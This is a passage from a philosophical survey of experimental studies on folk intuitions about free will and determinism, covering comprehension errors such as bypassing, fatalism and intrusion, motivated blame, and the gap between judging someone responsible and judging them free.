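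Variantism explains less about the people who agreed with both sets of statements about being the source. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* describes their commitments as sensitive to context, but they answered similarly worded statements on a single questionnaire. A variantist could say that each statement brings its own standard to mind. But if such a small change in wording counts as a change of context, variantism could explain almost any pair of conflicting answers.

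### When a conflict would make the concept incoherent

If Knobe is right that most people have both intuitions, it follows that the concept of free will is incoherent only if both intuitions express the concept's own rules, meaning what people have to accept to use the concept correctly. Many genuine intuitions don't express such rules. Inarimori and colleagues distinguish theories on which people only appear to have an intuition from theories on which they do have it, but it is biased or unreliable. Knobe's evidence counts against the first kind of theory but not the second.

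Ruth and the stolen soup can illustrate a conflict that would make the concept incoherent. Suppose she knowingly eats her colleague's soup because she values her own comfort above other people's property. She picked up this value as a child and never had any say about it. Now suppose that the ordinary concept includes two rules, based on the statements by Deery and colleagues:

1. If people act on their own values, what they do is up to them.
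2. What people do is up to them only if they had the final say about those values.

Eating the soup was up to Ruth by the first rule but not by the second. If "up to" means the same thing in both rules, the concept contradicts itself in her case. It would not contradict itself in the case of someone who had the final say about their values. But if Strawson is right that nobody could have that say, the contradiction would arise whenever anyone acted on their values.

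Agreement on a questionnaire isn't enough to show that both are rules of the concept. People would also have to keep both after seeing them side by side and applying them to Ruth, and to think that anyone who gave up either rule was no longer talking about the same thing. Deery and colleagues didn't test for this.

Some conflicts between a person's intuitions would not show that the concept is incoherent. Suppose Dana reads about Bill and his bomb. She thinks he acted freely, because he planned the murder and carried it out. But she also has the intuition that he didn't, because she makes the bypassing error about his planning. She is using only one rule, that people act freely when their plans and wants lead to what they do. She reaches two answers because she applies it to two pictures of what happened, the second of which is mistaken. Some researchers suspect that most participants misunderstand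 determinism. If so, conflicts like Dana's may be common.

Even after someone corrected her, Dana might still feel that Bill was swept along, just as "100 minutes" can still sound right after you have solved the puzzle about the machines.

Another possibility is that both intuitions are true in different senses. Knobe cites a study in which participants were asked about people who had broken the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Participants tended to agree both that these people had violated the rule "in a narrow sense" and that they had not truly violated it. Researchers could similarly ask whether people agree with the statement "There is a sense in which Bill acted freely, but ultimately he did not". If most people agreed, they would probably have two ideas of freedom, each of which might be consistent. If they rejected the statement but clearly understood determinism and still insisted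 both that Bill acted freely and that he didn't, the charge of incoherence would be much harder to answer.

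## The argument that people do not grasp determinism at all

Natural compatibilists, natural incompatibilists and Knobe disagree about what people think of freedom in a deterministic universe, but they all assume that people can think about such a universe. Samuel Murray, Elise Dykhuis and Thomas Nadelhoffer doubt this. If they are right, Dana's answer about Bill and his bomb doesn't support compatibilism or incompatibilism, because she never pictured Bill's actions as determined. Cokely and Feltz had warned in 2010, in *Questioning the Free Will Comprehension Question*, that many participants find determinism difficult, but for the next decade researchers mostly tested for one misunderstanding at a time, often the one that would discredit the other side's results.

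### The tracking problem

Murray and colleagues present their doubt as a set of premises that lead to a contradiction. In their terms, a judgment "tracks" determinism if it responds to the determinism in a story and not to something else, such as how nasty the crime is.

1. Participants' judgments about a story track what the researchers meant it to convey.
2. In studies of free will, what the researchers meant to convey is determinism.
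3. So participants' judgments about free will track determinism. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. If their judgments track determinism, they grasp the concept of determinism.
5. If they grasp the concept, they can draw the central inferences from it.
6. They can't draw those inferences.
7. So their judgments about free will don't track determinism. This follows from lines 4, 5 and 6.

Lines 3 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the five premises is false. Murray and colleagues name each way out.

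| Premise rejected | Name of the response | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nihilist | Stories can't reveal what people think about determinism |
| 2 | Miscommunication | Researchers have described determinism badly |
| 4 | Nonconceptualist | People can respond to determinism without having the concept |
| 5 | Noninferentialist | People can have the concept without drawing these inferences |
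| 6 | Competence | People can draw the inferences after all |

Someone might object to premise 5 by citing Tyler Burge's argument that a person can have the concept of arthritis while wrongly thinking it can affect the stomach. Belonging to a community that uses the word correctly is enough. Murray and colleagues reply that no such community exists for determinism, which has always been a topic for scholars. People also can't learn the concept by observation, because a deterministic universe and an undetermined one would look the same. They can learn it only by being told, and anyone who understood the explanation could draw the inferences. That leaves the nihilist and miscommunication responses. Murray and colleagues suspect that the nihilist is right about determinism, though not about everyday concepts such as knowledge.

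Premise 4 is easier to doubt than they allow. To judge Jim and the bank, participants need to understand that Jim does the same thing every time the universe restarts, and that he does it because of what he wants and decides. They may not need a general concept of determinism for that. A child without that concept can understand that a music box will play the same tune every time, and that bending one of its pins would change the tune.

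### Six statements about Jeremy

To support premise 6, Murray and colleagues gave 556 people one of seven standard stories. These included Supercomputer, two versions of Rollback, Nichols and Knobe's two universes, and the closed universe that is like a train on its tracks. Participants rated whether people in the story could have free will and be responsible, and then rated six statements from 1 to 7. An average above 4 on a pair of statements counted as an error. The wording varied with the story, and for Supercomputer it went roughly like this:

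| Error | Statements | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | It makes no sense to say that Jeremy "made his own choice" to rob the bank. It's "not up to Jeremy" whether he robs it. | 69% |
| Fatalism | Jeremy "would have ended up robbing the bank" whatever he tried to do. He will rob it "no matter what". | 82% |
| Intrusion | There was "at least a slight chance" that he could have chosen not to, with the laws and everything beforehand exactly the same. It was "open for Jeremy" to choose not to at the very moment he decided. | 55% |

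About a third of the participants made all three errors, and only 16 people, under 3%, made none. Yet all the participants had passed the usual comprehension question, which requires little more than recognising a sentence from the story.

The errors went together with different judgments about free will, as these average ratings show:

| | No bypassing error | Bypassing error |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion error | 4.2 | 2.7 |
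| Intrusion error | 5.3 | 5.3 |

People who made both errors gave the same ratings as people who made only the intrusion error. If the two errors had equally strong effects, their ratings should have been somewhere in the middle. Ratings of responsibility followed a similar pattern, although people who made neither error were neutral about free will but fairly sure about responsibility (5.4).

Murray and colleagues conclude that intrusion overrides bypassing when people form their judgments. But as with the earlier intrusion results, the judgment that Jeremy was free may have come first. "It was open for Jeremy to choose not to" is close to how many people would explain "he did it of his own free will". A strong association between the two may arise partly because they are two ways of saying the same thing.

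The bypassing figure is probably too high, because a person can agree with both bypassing statements without misunderstanding anything. Van Inwagen would presumably agree that robbing the bank is not up to Jeremy, because of the consequence argument, so he would count as having failed to grasp determinism. Murray and colleagues answer that in earlier data these statements correlated strongly with a third, that what Jeremy wants and believes has no effect on what he does. But Björnsson and Cova each found that people understand that third statement in more than one way too.

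Fatalism made no difference to the ratings of free will. This is strange if participants meant what they said, because someone who believed that Jeremy would rob the bank whatever he tried should hesitate to call him free. Perhaps they took "no matter what" less literally than the researchers did. Or perhaps they believed it but didn't think it ruled out free will, like the many participants in the twenty-country survey who called Martin free although he would have killed Adam either way.

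### At least 47 people in every hundred

The same three researchers had already tested for these errors in two studies, described in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*. One used Nichols and Knobe's universes and the other used Supercomputer. Each participant rated four statements about a single error.

| Error | Universe A | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | 91% | 43% |
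| Fatalism | 90% | 67% |
| Intrusion | 57% | 71% |

Bypassing was more common with the story known for incompatibilist answers, and intrusion was more common with the one known for compatibilist answers. Each side in the debate could therefore suspect that confusion explained the results from the other's favourite story. The researchers concluded that neither story provides any reliable evidence about free will.

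Cova and Martinez (2024), in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, noticed something odd about the figures for Universe A. Suppose 100 people rate both sets of statements about John, who decides to have french fries. Ninety of them agree that John will have the fries no matter what, which leaves ten who don't. Fifty-seven agree that he might not have had them even with everything beforehand the same. Even if all ten of the people who reject fatalism are among those 57, the other 47 accept fatalism as well. Writing f for the share who accept fatalism and i for the share who accept intrusion, the share who accept both is at least

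f + i − 1 = 0.90 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.47.

Those 47 people would be saying both that nothing else could have happened and that something else could.

The 47% is an inference, because the 90% came from one group of 101 people and the 57% from another of 92. With groups of that size, the true minimum could plausibly lie between 35% and 59%. People who saw both sets of statements might also have noticed the clash and changed an answer. Murray and colleagues' later study removes this doubt, since everyone in it rated all six statements. Their counts imply that 243 of the 556 participants, or 44%, made both errors. We would expect about 251 if accepting fatalism had no bearing on accepting intrusion, so participants treated two nearly opposite claims as though they were unrelated.

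The one consistent way to accept both is to think that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank but would somehow have ended up robbing it. That view isn't determinism. It is harder to see how it could reconcile the answers of the 190 people who made all three errors, since they also tended to agree that Jeremy made no choice of his own.

There are three main explanations for these answers. Samuel Murray thinks people have no concept of determinism, so they have no settled idea of Jeremy's universe to base their answers on. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, and that the answers accurately reflect the conflict. Cova and Martinez think people understand the story well enough but misread the questions about it.

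### Sending someone back to watch

Cova and Martinez needed a check on comprehension that didn't use the disputed statements. In their first study, 180 Americans read about the two universes and then about three events in Universe A: lightning strikes one of three trees, a cat chooses one of three baskets to sleep in, and a woman chooses one of three desserts. Participants rated four intrusion statements about each event. They were also asked to imagine a time traveller who goes back ten minutes, hundreds of times, and watches without interfering, and to say whether the same thing would happen every time. Finally, they rated the statements in the determinism scale, for example that everything in Universe A had to happen just as it did, given what came before.

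For the woman's dessert, 28% of participants failed on the intrusion statements, 18% on the time-travel question and 7% on the determinism scale. These rates are far below the 57% and 55% in the studies by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer. The rates were almost identical for the cat and for the lightning, which nobody supposes has free will. This is a problem for the intrusion hypothesis, which says people make the error because they think human choices in particular escape determinism.

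The second study varied the moral character of the act, since a dessert might be too dull to provoke the error. Each of the 296 participants read that someone named Jeremy bakes a chocolate cake, robs a bank, or saves a drowning child. Between 29% and 35% failed on the intrusion statements, and between 7% and 18% failed on the time-travel question. The moral character of the act made no clear difference to either failure rate.

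Participants might have given the right answers without taking in what they had read. In the third study, the researchers therefore asked 764 people about either Universe A or the undetermined Universe B. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement with the intrusion statements was below −1 for Universe A and above 2 for Universe B. When asked how often John would choose french fries in 100 replays, about three quarters of the Universe A group said 100, compared with about a fifth of the Universe B group. Most people had evidently noticed which universe they were reading about.

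The researchers also read participants' explanations of their answers. When the question was about people in general, no one who held people in Universe A responsible explained this by explicitly denying that the universe was deterministic. When it was about Bill, 1.6% did. This is weaker evidence than the answers to the replay question, because people seldom write down what they take for granted.

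People who had read about Bill agreed more with the intrusion statements than those asked about people in general, but both groups answered the replay question the same way. Cova and Martinez suggest that some participants took "could have decided differently" to mean the conditional ability, which people attribute more readily to a particular person with a motive. They may be right, but the replay question was always about John and his lunch, so reading about Bill's murders may have influenced answers to it less.

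Cova and Martinez report a similar finding by Giraud and colleagues, who told participants about someone sent back to live through the same day repeatedly. Participants understood that everything else would replay identically, yet many still agreed with intrusion statements. Lim and colleagues objected that some of Murray and colleagues' intrusion statements don't make clear that the past stays fixed. For example, "It was open for Jeremy to choose not to" can be true in the conditional sense. When Lim and colleagues rewrote the statements to hold the past fixed, significantly fewer people agreed.

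### Praise for a bank robber

Even so, rewording can't explain why the first three studies produced so few intrusion errors, because most of their intrusion statements closely followed the old ones. In the fourth study, Cova and Martinez tested whether the difference came from the participants. Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer had recruited theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Cova and Martinez had used Prolific. Both online services pay people to complete tasks such as surveys. Cova and Martinez ran one survey on both services at the same time, with 287 people from Mechanical Turk and 238 from Prolific. Everyone rated statements about all three errors. Some answered about John in Universe A and others about Jeremy robbing a bank there, so the table gives two figures where the versions differed.

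| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing errors | 90%, 92% | 90%, 82% |
| Fatalism errors | 94%, 91% | 92%, 86% |
| Intrusion errors | 76%, 81% | 24%, 27% |
| Failed the replay question | 77%, 75% | 20%, 25% |
| Failed the determinism scale | 10%, 8% | 4%, 8% |
| Correlation between fatalism and intrusion | 0.02 | −0.56 |

We can repeat the calculation that gave 47%, this time with the same people rating both sets of statements. At least 70% of people on Mechanical Turk must have made both errors, compared with a minimum of about 13 to 15% on Prolific. (Cova and Martinez count a neutral average as an error, so these figures are a little high.) People on Prolific who accepted fatalism tended to reject intrusion, as they should, whereas the two answers were uncorrelated on Mechanical Turk.

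Many of the people on Mechanical Turk were probably not reading. More than half agreed that Jeremy deserved praise for robbing the bank, although 88% also agreed that he deserved blame. Most agreed that Jeremy or John lived in Universe A, which was true, but most also failed to reject the statement that he lived in Universe B. Cova and Martinez think that many participants clicked more or less at random on the right-hand side of the scale, where the "agree" answers are. In earlier surveys they had hidden the statement "I can shoot lasers with my eyes" among the questions, and a sizable proportion of Mechanical Turk participants agreed with it.

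Clicking on the right would also explain why almost everyone passed the determinism scale, where the correct answer is always to agree. Passing it is then poor evidence of understanding, even for the participants on Prolific. The replay question is a better check, because a careless participant would pass only by choosing exactly 100 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Carelessness may not explain all of the earlier results. Cova and Martinez say that the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk began to fall seriously around 2020, so their sample may have been worse than the earlier ones. In Murray and colleagues' study, bypassing errors ranged from 54% for one story to 85% for another, which wouldn't happen if everyone had clicked at random. Still, the answers about fatalism and intrusion in that study were as unrelated as those of the careless group in the fourth study. The participants in the 2020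 study of intrusion in Supercomputer and Rollback also came from Mechanical Turk.

Even in the better Prolific sample, more than four in five people still made the bypassing and fatalism errors. If the statements used to detect these errors measure what they are supposed to, most of the attentive participants understood that only one thing could happen in Universe A, but thought it would happen whatever anyone wanted or tried.

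### A longer description of Universe A

For the fifth study, Cova and Martinez rewrote the story to prevent these two errors. The new version explains that the laws of nature leave no room for chance, so a machine, an animal or a person in a given state can act in only one way. It adds that none of them would act that way "no matter what", because in a different state they would act differently. For example, John was certain to have french fries, given his beliefs and preferences. But if he had decided to lose weight, he might not have had them, and if he had tried to get something else, he would probably have got it. The 262 participants then read that Jeremy, in this universe, either robs a bank or saves a child.

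| | Jeremy robs a bank | Jeremy saves a child |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing errors, original statements | 15% | 29% |
| Bypassing errors, newer statements | 38% | 46% |
| Fatalism errors | 54% | 62% |
| Intrusion errors | 39% | 36% |
| Failed the replay question | 20% | 8% |

Both rows for bypassing come from the same participants. The original statements, by Murray and Nahmias, are about what actually happened, for example that Jeremy's decision had no effect on what he did. Most of the newer statements, by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, are about what would have happened if he had wanted something else. A researcher could therefore report that 15% or 38% of people misunderstood the robbery story, depending on which set of statements they used.

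Fatalism still looks like a majority error, but the four statements that make up the measure gave very different results.

| Statement about Jeremy's universe | Disagreed |
|---|---|
| There is no sense in which events could have gone differently | 37% |
| Jeremy would have ended up doing it whatever he tried | 34% |
| Jeremy will do it no matter what | 32% |
| It had to happen even if the past had been different | 70% |

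Only the last statement is explicit about what separates fatalism from determinism, and most people rejected it. In the first of the two studies in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, leaving out the same statement had already made the fatalism measure considerably more consistent, which suggests that participants treated it differently from the other three. Many people may take "no matter what" to mean that Jeremy does it in every replay, which is true.

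Responses to the second statement are harder to explain away. According to the story, if John had tried to have something different, he would probably have had something different. Yet only about a third of participants disagreed that Jeremy would have ended up robbing the bank, or saving the child, whatever he tried. Perhaps they reasoned that Jeremy was never going to try anything else. But people would also answer this way if they had read the explanation without understanding it.

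Intrusion errors rose from 27% for the bank robbery on Prolific in the fourth study to 39% in the fifth, although the new description was meant to be clearer. A pessimist would expect this. If people can't imagine human action as both determined and effective, then telling them that Jeremy's decisions matter should lead them to suppose that he could have decided otherwise. But only 20% failed the replay question, which suggests that the rise may not reflect a failure to grasp determinism. Participants had just read several times that people could act differently if something beforehand were different, so more of them may have had that conditional ability in mind.

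About 59% of participants passed both the replay question and the original bypassing questions. When Cova and Martinez also required them to pass the intrusion statements and the determinism scale, the share fell to 36%. So between a third and three fifths of people understood a one-page explanation well enough to picture a determined person whose decisions still have effects. Bypassing, fatalism and intrusion together explained only about 4 to 6% of the variation in blame and praise, and Cova and Martinez conclude that the remaining errors hardly matter. They argue against the pessimist that if the error questions are accurate, the errors have little influence, and if they aren't, nobody has shown that people make the errors. But the questions could be partly accurate, in which case the errors would have more influence than the study measured.

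Lim and colleagues tried to explain determinism with videos. The videos produced less intrusion than Supercomputer and less bypassing than the two universes. Average ratings of free will after the videos fell between those for the two written stories, as we would expect if intrusion had been raising the ratings for Supercomputer and bypassing had been lowering them for the two universes. But Lim and colleagues found that people understand deterministic systems differently when there are humans in them, whereas Cova and Martinez found no difference between the lightning and the woman.

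Researchers can also teach people about determinism directly. Inarimori and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read a definition of complete causation, worked through examples and went on to the main questions only if they answered a test correctly. They worry that the idea of open choices is so deeply held that only serious philosophical training could remove it. The results with the longer description and the videos suggest that this is too pessimistic. But the more people have to be taught, the less certain it is that their answers reflect the concept they had beforehand.

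### What would separate the three explanations

Samuel Murray and Knobe discussed the contradictory answers in May 2025, in the comments on the post where Knobe had compared extreme views about determinism to extreme views about abortion. Murray objected that the answers were inconsistent, not just extreme. The equivalent in an abortion survey would be participants who said both that abortion violates the fetus's right to life and that it doesn't kill anything. The natural conclusion would be that they didn't know what they were talking about.

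Knobe replied that people with conflicting intuitions should be expected to give inconsistent answers. The two soon agreed that rewriting the stories was pointless, and that they disagreed about whether there is any folk concept of determinism. Murray suggested that there may be no folk concept of nuclear fission, that there is clearly one of love, and that socialism is a borderline case. He conceded that inconsistency alone can't show that people lack a concept. Knobe asked what evidence might settle their disagreement, but neither had a ready answer.

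Neither of them discussed the possibility that participants had misread the questions. If we include it, the three explanations make different predictions about attentive participants:

| Test | No concept of determinism | Conflicting intuitions | Misread questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statements spell out exactly what stays the same | Contradictions remain | Contradictions remain | Most contradictions disappear |
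| Participants apply the story to a new case | They do little better than guess | They apply it correctly | They apply it correctly |
| The story is about lightning, not a person | Contradictions are as common | Contradictions are rarer | Contradictions are as common |
| Participants see their two answers together | They drop one without much reason | They feel drawn to both | They say they meant something else |

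The lightning test bears on Knobe's explanation because Knobe thinks people regard human action as special. The last test would be the most informative. Researchers could show participants that they had agreed both that Jeremy will rob the bank no matter what and that he might not, ask them to explain, and then ask the same questions again a week later. Participants should still feel the conflict if their intuitions conflict, but might well give a different pair of answers if they have no concept of determinism. None of the studies by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer or by Cova and Martinez included this test.

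The evidence from the first test favours misreading. Far more people gave the correct answer about fatalism when the statement mentioned a different past, and fewer made the intrusion error when the statement held the past fixed. In the second test, most attentive participants could say what would happen if a time traveller watched the event again, though the story hadn't said so in those words. This is hard to reconcile with Murray's view that people can't draw inferences from determinism at all. The third test has given mixed results, and Cova and Martinez used it only for intrusion.

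Murray could still be right about a large minority, and perhaps about the many people who were told that trying makes a difference and didn't disagree with a statement that it doesn't. But even if nobody outside philosophy had a concept of determinism, people could have a perfectly good concept of free will. People in 1900 had a concept of death but not of brain death. To find out whether their concept covered a patient whose heart was beating but whose brain had permanently stopped working, someone would first have had to explain the case to them.

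## Whether judgments of blame reveal the concept

Few people ever think about determinism, but nearly everyone blames others and makes excuses. So philosophers could also investigate what people mean by free will by looking at when people hold one another responsible, rather than at the definitions they offer. Linguists similarly infer rules of grammar from many judgments by native speakers, who can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

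### Resentment and excuses

P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, gave this approach its classic form in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". He thought philosophers had neglected what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show us. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it far less.

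Suppose a colleague resents Ruth for eating his soup. He will stop resenting her if he learns that she mistook it for her own, because her mistake showed no disregard for him. He will probably also stop if he learns that she suffers from severe delusions, and he will start to think about how to help or manage her. P. F. Strawson argued that determinism provides neither kind of excuse. It doesn't imply that Ruth made a mistake about the soup, and it can't imply that everybody's mind is abnormal. Strawson also doubted that people could give up reactive attitudes such as resentment for the sake of a theory, because they would have to give up ordinary friendship and love as well.

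Galen Strawson answered in *Freedom and Belief* (1986) that incompatibilist intuitions are natural too. People who think about determinism often feel that nobody could deserve blame if it were true, and this feeling is as much a fact about human beings as resentment is.

P. F. Strawson was describing a practice, not defining free will. To get from the practice to the concept, we need the common definition of free will as the control that responsibility requires. We can then argue from Dana's judgment of Bill, the murderer in Universe A:

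1. Free will is the control people need in order to deserve blame.
2. Dana understands that Bill's universe is deterministic, and she judges that he deserves blame.
3. So Dana's judgment implies that someone in a deterministic universe can have free will.

Dana doesn't need any opinion about the phrase "free will" for this to work. As Cova points out, people distinguished willing acts from acts under duress long before medieval philosophers such as Aquinas wrote about *liberum arbitrium*, or free choice. Some evidence also suggests that people consider control when they blame. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* that moral judgments depend on whether people think the particular wrongdoer was capable of choosing, not on how strongly they believe in free will in general.

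### Wanting to blame

The argument assumes that Dana blames Bill because she thinks he had enough control. Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, proposed that the reverse is often true: people believe in free will because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. They reported that thinking about an immoral act strengthened people's belief that humans in general have free will. *Political differences in free will belief are driven by differences in moralization* reports that liberals and conservatives attributed equal free will when they thought an act equally wrong, but conservatives attributed less than liberals did when they thought it less wrong.

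Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, applied the idea to compatibilism. If people call free will compatible with determinism because they want to go on blaming, their answers reflect that desire and not their concept of free will. This differs from the earlier proposal that anger at Bill distorts people's judgments, because it depends on whether people want to hold someone responsible, not on how upset they are. Clark and colleagues therefore don't think the review of 30 studies counts against them, since it compared worse wrongs with milder ones, and people want to blame someone for both.

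They ran seven studies. In the first, 106 students read a passage saying either that human behaviour is determined or that it isn't. All of them then said whether people could be free and responsible if everything they do is the inevitable result of earlier causes. Of those who had read that behaviour is determined, 44% said yes, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers infer that determinism threatened the students' belief in responsibility, and that the students protected this belief by calling responsibility compatible with determinism. But only the passage on determinism explained that people would have decided differently if earlier events had been different, which makes determinism sound less like fatalism.

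In the second study, 370 students read that scientists had discovered either that human behaviour is inevitable or that it isn't. They then said whether it would make sense to hold people responsible, to blame a man who murdered his wife, or to praise a man who gave 90% of his salary to a children's cancer centre.

| Said it would make sense to | Behaviour is inevitable | Behaviour is not inevitable |
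|---|---|---|
| Hold people in general responsible | 34% | 71% |
| Blame the murderer | 42% | 86% |
| Praise the donor | 55% | 79% |

The moral examples mattered about equally whether or not behaviour was inevitable. The researchers had predicted that the examples would matter mainly when it was inevitable, because only then would responsibility need defending. When behaviour was inevitable, the donor also raised agreement more than the murderer did, so a desire to punish can't be the whole explanation.

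The third study found the opposite of what Clark and colleagues expected. They asked 356 students to assume either that determinism is true or that people have free will, and then to say whether the other claim could also be true. They expected students who assumed determinism to insist on free will, especially when the example was a robbery. But only 21% of those students said free will could also exist, whereas 42% of those who assumed free will said determinism could also be true. When the example was a man eating pasta, about a third said yes in either order. Clark and colleagues still took this as support for their theory, suggesting that students gave whichever answer seemed most likely to uphold responsibility. But if the theory could have explained either result, this one is not much evidence for it.

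When they repeated the robbery version with 192 students, the gap shrank to 27% versus 21%, which could easily be chance. When asked, over 90% of these students said their belief in free will and responsibility had influenced their answers, although the instructions told them to set their own beliefs aside. This is the most direct evidence of motivated answers in the seven studies, but students who had called the two claims incompatible reported almost as much influence as those who had called them compatible.

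In the next study, 162 students judged whether free will is compatible with determinism before and after reading an argument that society should hold people responsible even without free will, because punishment deters. The researchers expected students to become less compatibilist once blame no longer depended on free will. The change was small enough to be due to chance. The text describes it as a fall, but the printed averages rose from 3.8 to 4.0.

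The last two studies were about other beliefs. Of 101 people, 65% thought that immaterial souls are compatible with determinism, and people who believed in souls were more likely to think so. The researchers concede that this needn't be irrational. They then gave 201 people a description of how apes reason, with one of two endings. The first said that if other primates have free will, then the kind of free will that makes humans responsible exists. The second said that if other primates have free will, then that kind of human free will does not exist. Average belief in primate free will was 69 out of 100 with the first ending and 57 with the second.

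This is logical for someone who is sure that humans are free, though Clark and colleagues call it irrational. If apes having free will would mean that humans don't, and humans do, then apes don't. Participants' ratings of the passage itself are harder to defend. They thought it supported primate free will much less with the second ending (49 versus 70), although the evidence about apes was the same.

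The older surveys also provide mixed support. In the Supercomputer study, more students thought Jeremy could have chosen otherwise when he robbed a bank than when he saved a child or went jogging. Clark and colleagues attribute this to a desire to blame the robber. But students were just as willing to say that Jeremy acted of his own free will when he went jogging, which gave them no reason to blame him.

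Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols found that people are much more willing to allow free choice and responsibility in a determined universe if it is our own. Clark and colleagues also cite this finding, which they take to show that people want to keep blaming their fellow humans. P. F. Strawson would have expected the same result for a different reason. We have relationships with the people in our own universe, and learning about determinism wouldn't end those relationships.

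Monroe and Ysidron (2019) tried to replicate the 2014 findings, not the later ones about compatibilism. They ran two exact replications and one close one, and found no evidence that reading about an immoral act increases belief in free will in general. They did confirm that people attribute more free will to someone who acts immorally than to someone who does something neutral. But in a new experiment, people also attributed more free will to those who did something unusually good or merely strange.

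Monroe and Ysidron explain this without appealing to a desire to blame. People expect others to follow norms, so when someone doesn't, they infer that the person must have wanted to act that way. They see acting on that desire despite pressure to conform as an exercise of free will. Monroe and Ysidron conclude that when people talk about free will, they mean only that someone chose according to their own desires and could overcome constraints, and are not making metaphysical claims. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a person might think that free will requires an open future and take norm-breaking behaviour as a sign of one.

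Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2021), in *Motivated Free Will Belief*, answered with 14 new studies of 4,014 people, which consistently supported the motivated account, and with meta-analyses of the existing data. They found a correlation of 0.25 between immoral acts and how much free will people attribute to the person who commits them (about 6% of the variation in people's answers), and of 0.13 between immoral acts and belief in free will in general (about 2%). Clark et al. call the evidence favourable but "not dispositive". According to Kirfel and Phillips (2022), the remaining dispute is about why people attribute more free will to those who behave abnormally.

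Even if the motivated account is right, these effects are too small to explain why most people blame Bill. The account also supports the definition in the argument about Dana, because people would have no reason to adjust their view of free will to blame someone unless they thought blame required free will.

### Blaming people in fated universes

Adam Feltz and his colleague Millan suggested, more radically, that people don't consult any standard of control. They reasoned that compatibilists require people's wants and decisions to influence what happens, so a real compatibilist should deny free will to someone who is fated to act. In five studies, they compared deterministic stories, such as the one about Bill, with fatalistic ones. Many participants who granted free will in the deterministic stories also granted it in the fatalistic ones. Feltz and Millan concluded that these people had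 "free will no matter what" intuitions rather than compatibilist ones.

Eric Mandelbaum and David Ripley proposed a similar account in 2012, called "Norm Broken, Agent Responsible". On this account, people hold someone responsible as soon as they notice that a norm has been broken. This would explain why they blame Bill but deny that people in general can be responsible in Universe A, because Bill's story describes a murder and the general question doesn't mention any wrongdoing.

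Andow and Cova (2015), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, reply that Feltz and Millan misunderstood what compatibilists are committed to saying about fatalism. People can be fated to do something and still do it for their own reasons, as Martin does in the story about the chip in his brain. Some compatibilists think an action is free so long as it comes from the person's own mind in the right way. They can consistently call Martin free, but not someone whose action bypasses their mind.

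Andow and Cova therefore compared fatalistic stories with and without bypassing. When a character's mental states caused his decision, most participants said he was free and responsible, even though he would have decided the same way whatever he had wanted. In another story, a magic book contains everyone's future, and if people try to depart from it, the book forces them to act against their will. It forces a man named John to kill his wife. Most participants said that John didn't act of his own free will and wasn't responsible, although his wife died and he broke as serious a norm as Bill did.

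The same thing happened in Cova's study of John, a neuroscientist who gets his aunt's neighbour, Bill, to kill her. Participants gave ratings from −3 to 3. In each cell of the table, the first average is for a version in which Bill hated the aunt, and the second is for one in which Bill and the aunt were friends.

| What John does | Bill is responsible | Bill has free will |
|---|---|---|
| Takes control of Bill's body | −2.2, −2.4 | −2.7, −2.8 |
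| Gives Bill an irresistible urge | −1.1, −1.9 | −2.2, −2.7 |
| Offers Bill money | 2.1, 2.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The aunt dies in every case, but participants blamed Bill only when he killed her for money. They were also less sure that the implanted urge excused him if he already hated her, presumably because the killing then fitted his own attitude towards her.

These results refute the claim that people blame others no matter what, but not a milder version of Mandelbaum and Ripley's account, on which people assume that a wrongdoer is responsible until they hear a good excuse. P. F. Strawson described ordinary blame in a similar way. If the milder version is right, most people blame Bill in Universe A because they don't think determinism excuses him. An incompatibilist could answer that these people haven't grasped what determinism involves. But Cova and Martinez found that participants who passed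 their comprehension checks blamed people too. Among participants given their longer description of determinism, 94 passed every check on determinism and bypassing that Cova and Martinez relied on. In this group, 83% of those who read about Jeremy robbing a bank blamed him, and 88% of those who read about him saving a child praised him.

### Responsible but not free

A harder problem for the argument about Dana is that many people accept its second step but reject its conclusion. When Cova and Martinez asked about Bill murdering his family in Universe A, 67% of participants agreed that he was morally responsible, but only 44% agreed that he had free will. The same participants answered both questions, so at least 23% of them held Bill responsible without agreeing that he had free will. Cova and Martinez found a similar gap in their later studies.

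| Story | Deserves blame or praise | Has free will |
|---|---|---|
| Bill kills his family in Universe A | 70% | 44% |
| Bill kills his family in Universe B | 100% | 98% |
| Jeremy robs a bank in Universe A | 64% | 48% |
| Jeremy robs a bank, longer description of determinism | 84% | 66% |
| Jeremy saves a child, longer description of determinism | 87% | 66% |

If free will is by definition the control that responsibility requires, these participants contradicted themselves. But van Inwagen understands free will as the ability to do otherwise. On that definition, someone can consistently say that Bill is responsible without free will, which is close to Fischer's view. So participants may have two concepts, one of having an open future and one of the control that makes people responsible.

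Cova thinks the phrase "free will" misleads participants, and the story about killing for money supports this. Nothing in the story suggests that Bill's choice was determined, yet participants were much surer that he was responsible than that he had free will. Cova suggests that Bill's desperate need for money put pressure on him, and that some people say "free will" only when there is no such pressure. We use the phrase this way when we ask whether someone signed a contract of their own free will, but most philosophical theories would count Bill's choice as free.

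Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the gap disappears in Universe B. Bill has the same motive there and commits the same murder, but participants granted him free will about as readily as they blamed him. Something about determinism makes people reluctant to say "free will" even when they are willing to blame. If the phrase misleads them, it does so by suggesting that the future must be open, which is hard to distinguish from an open future being part of what they mean by the phrase.

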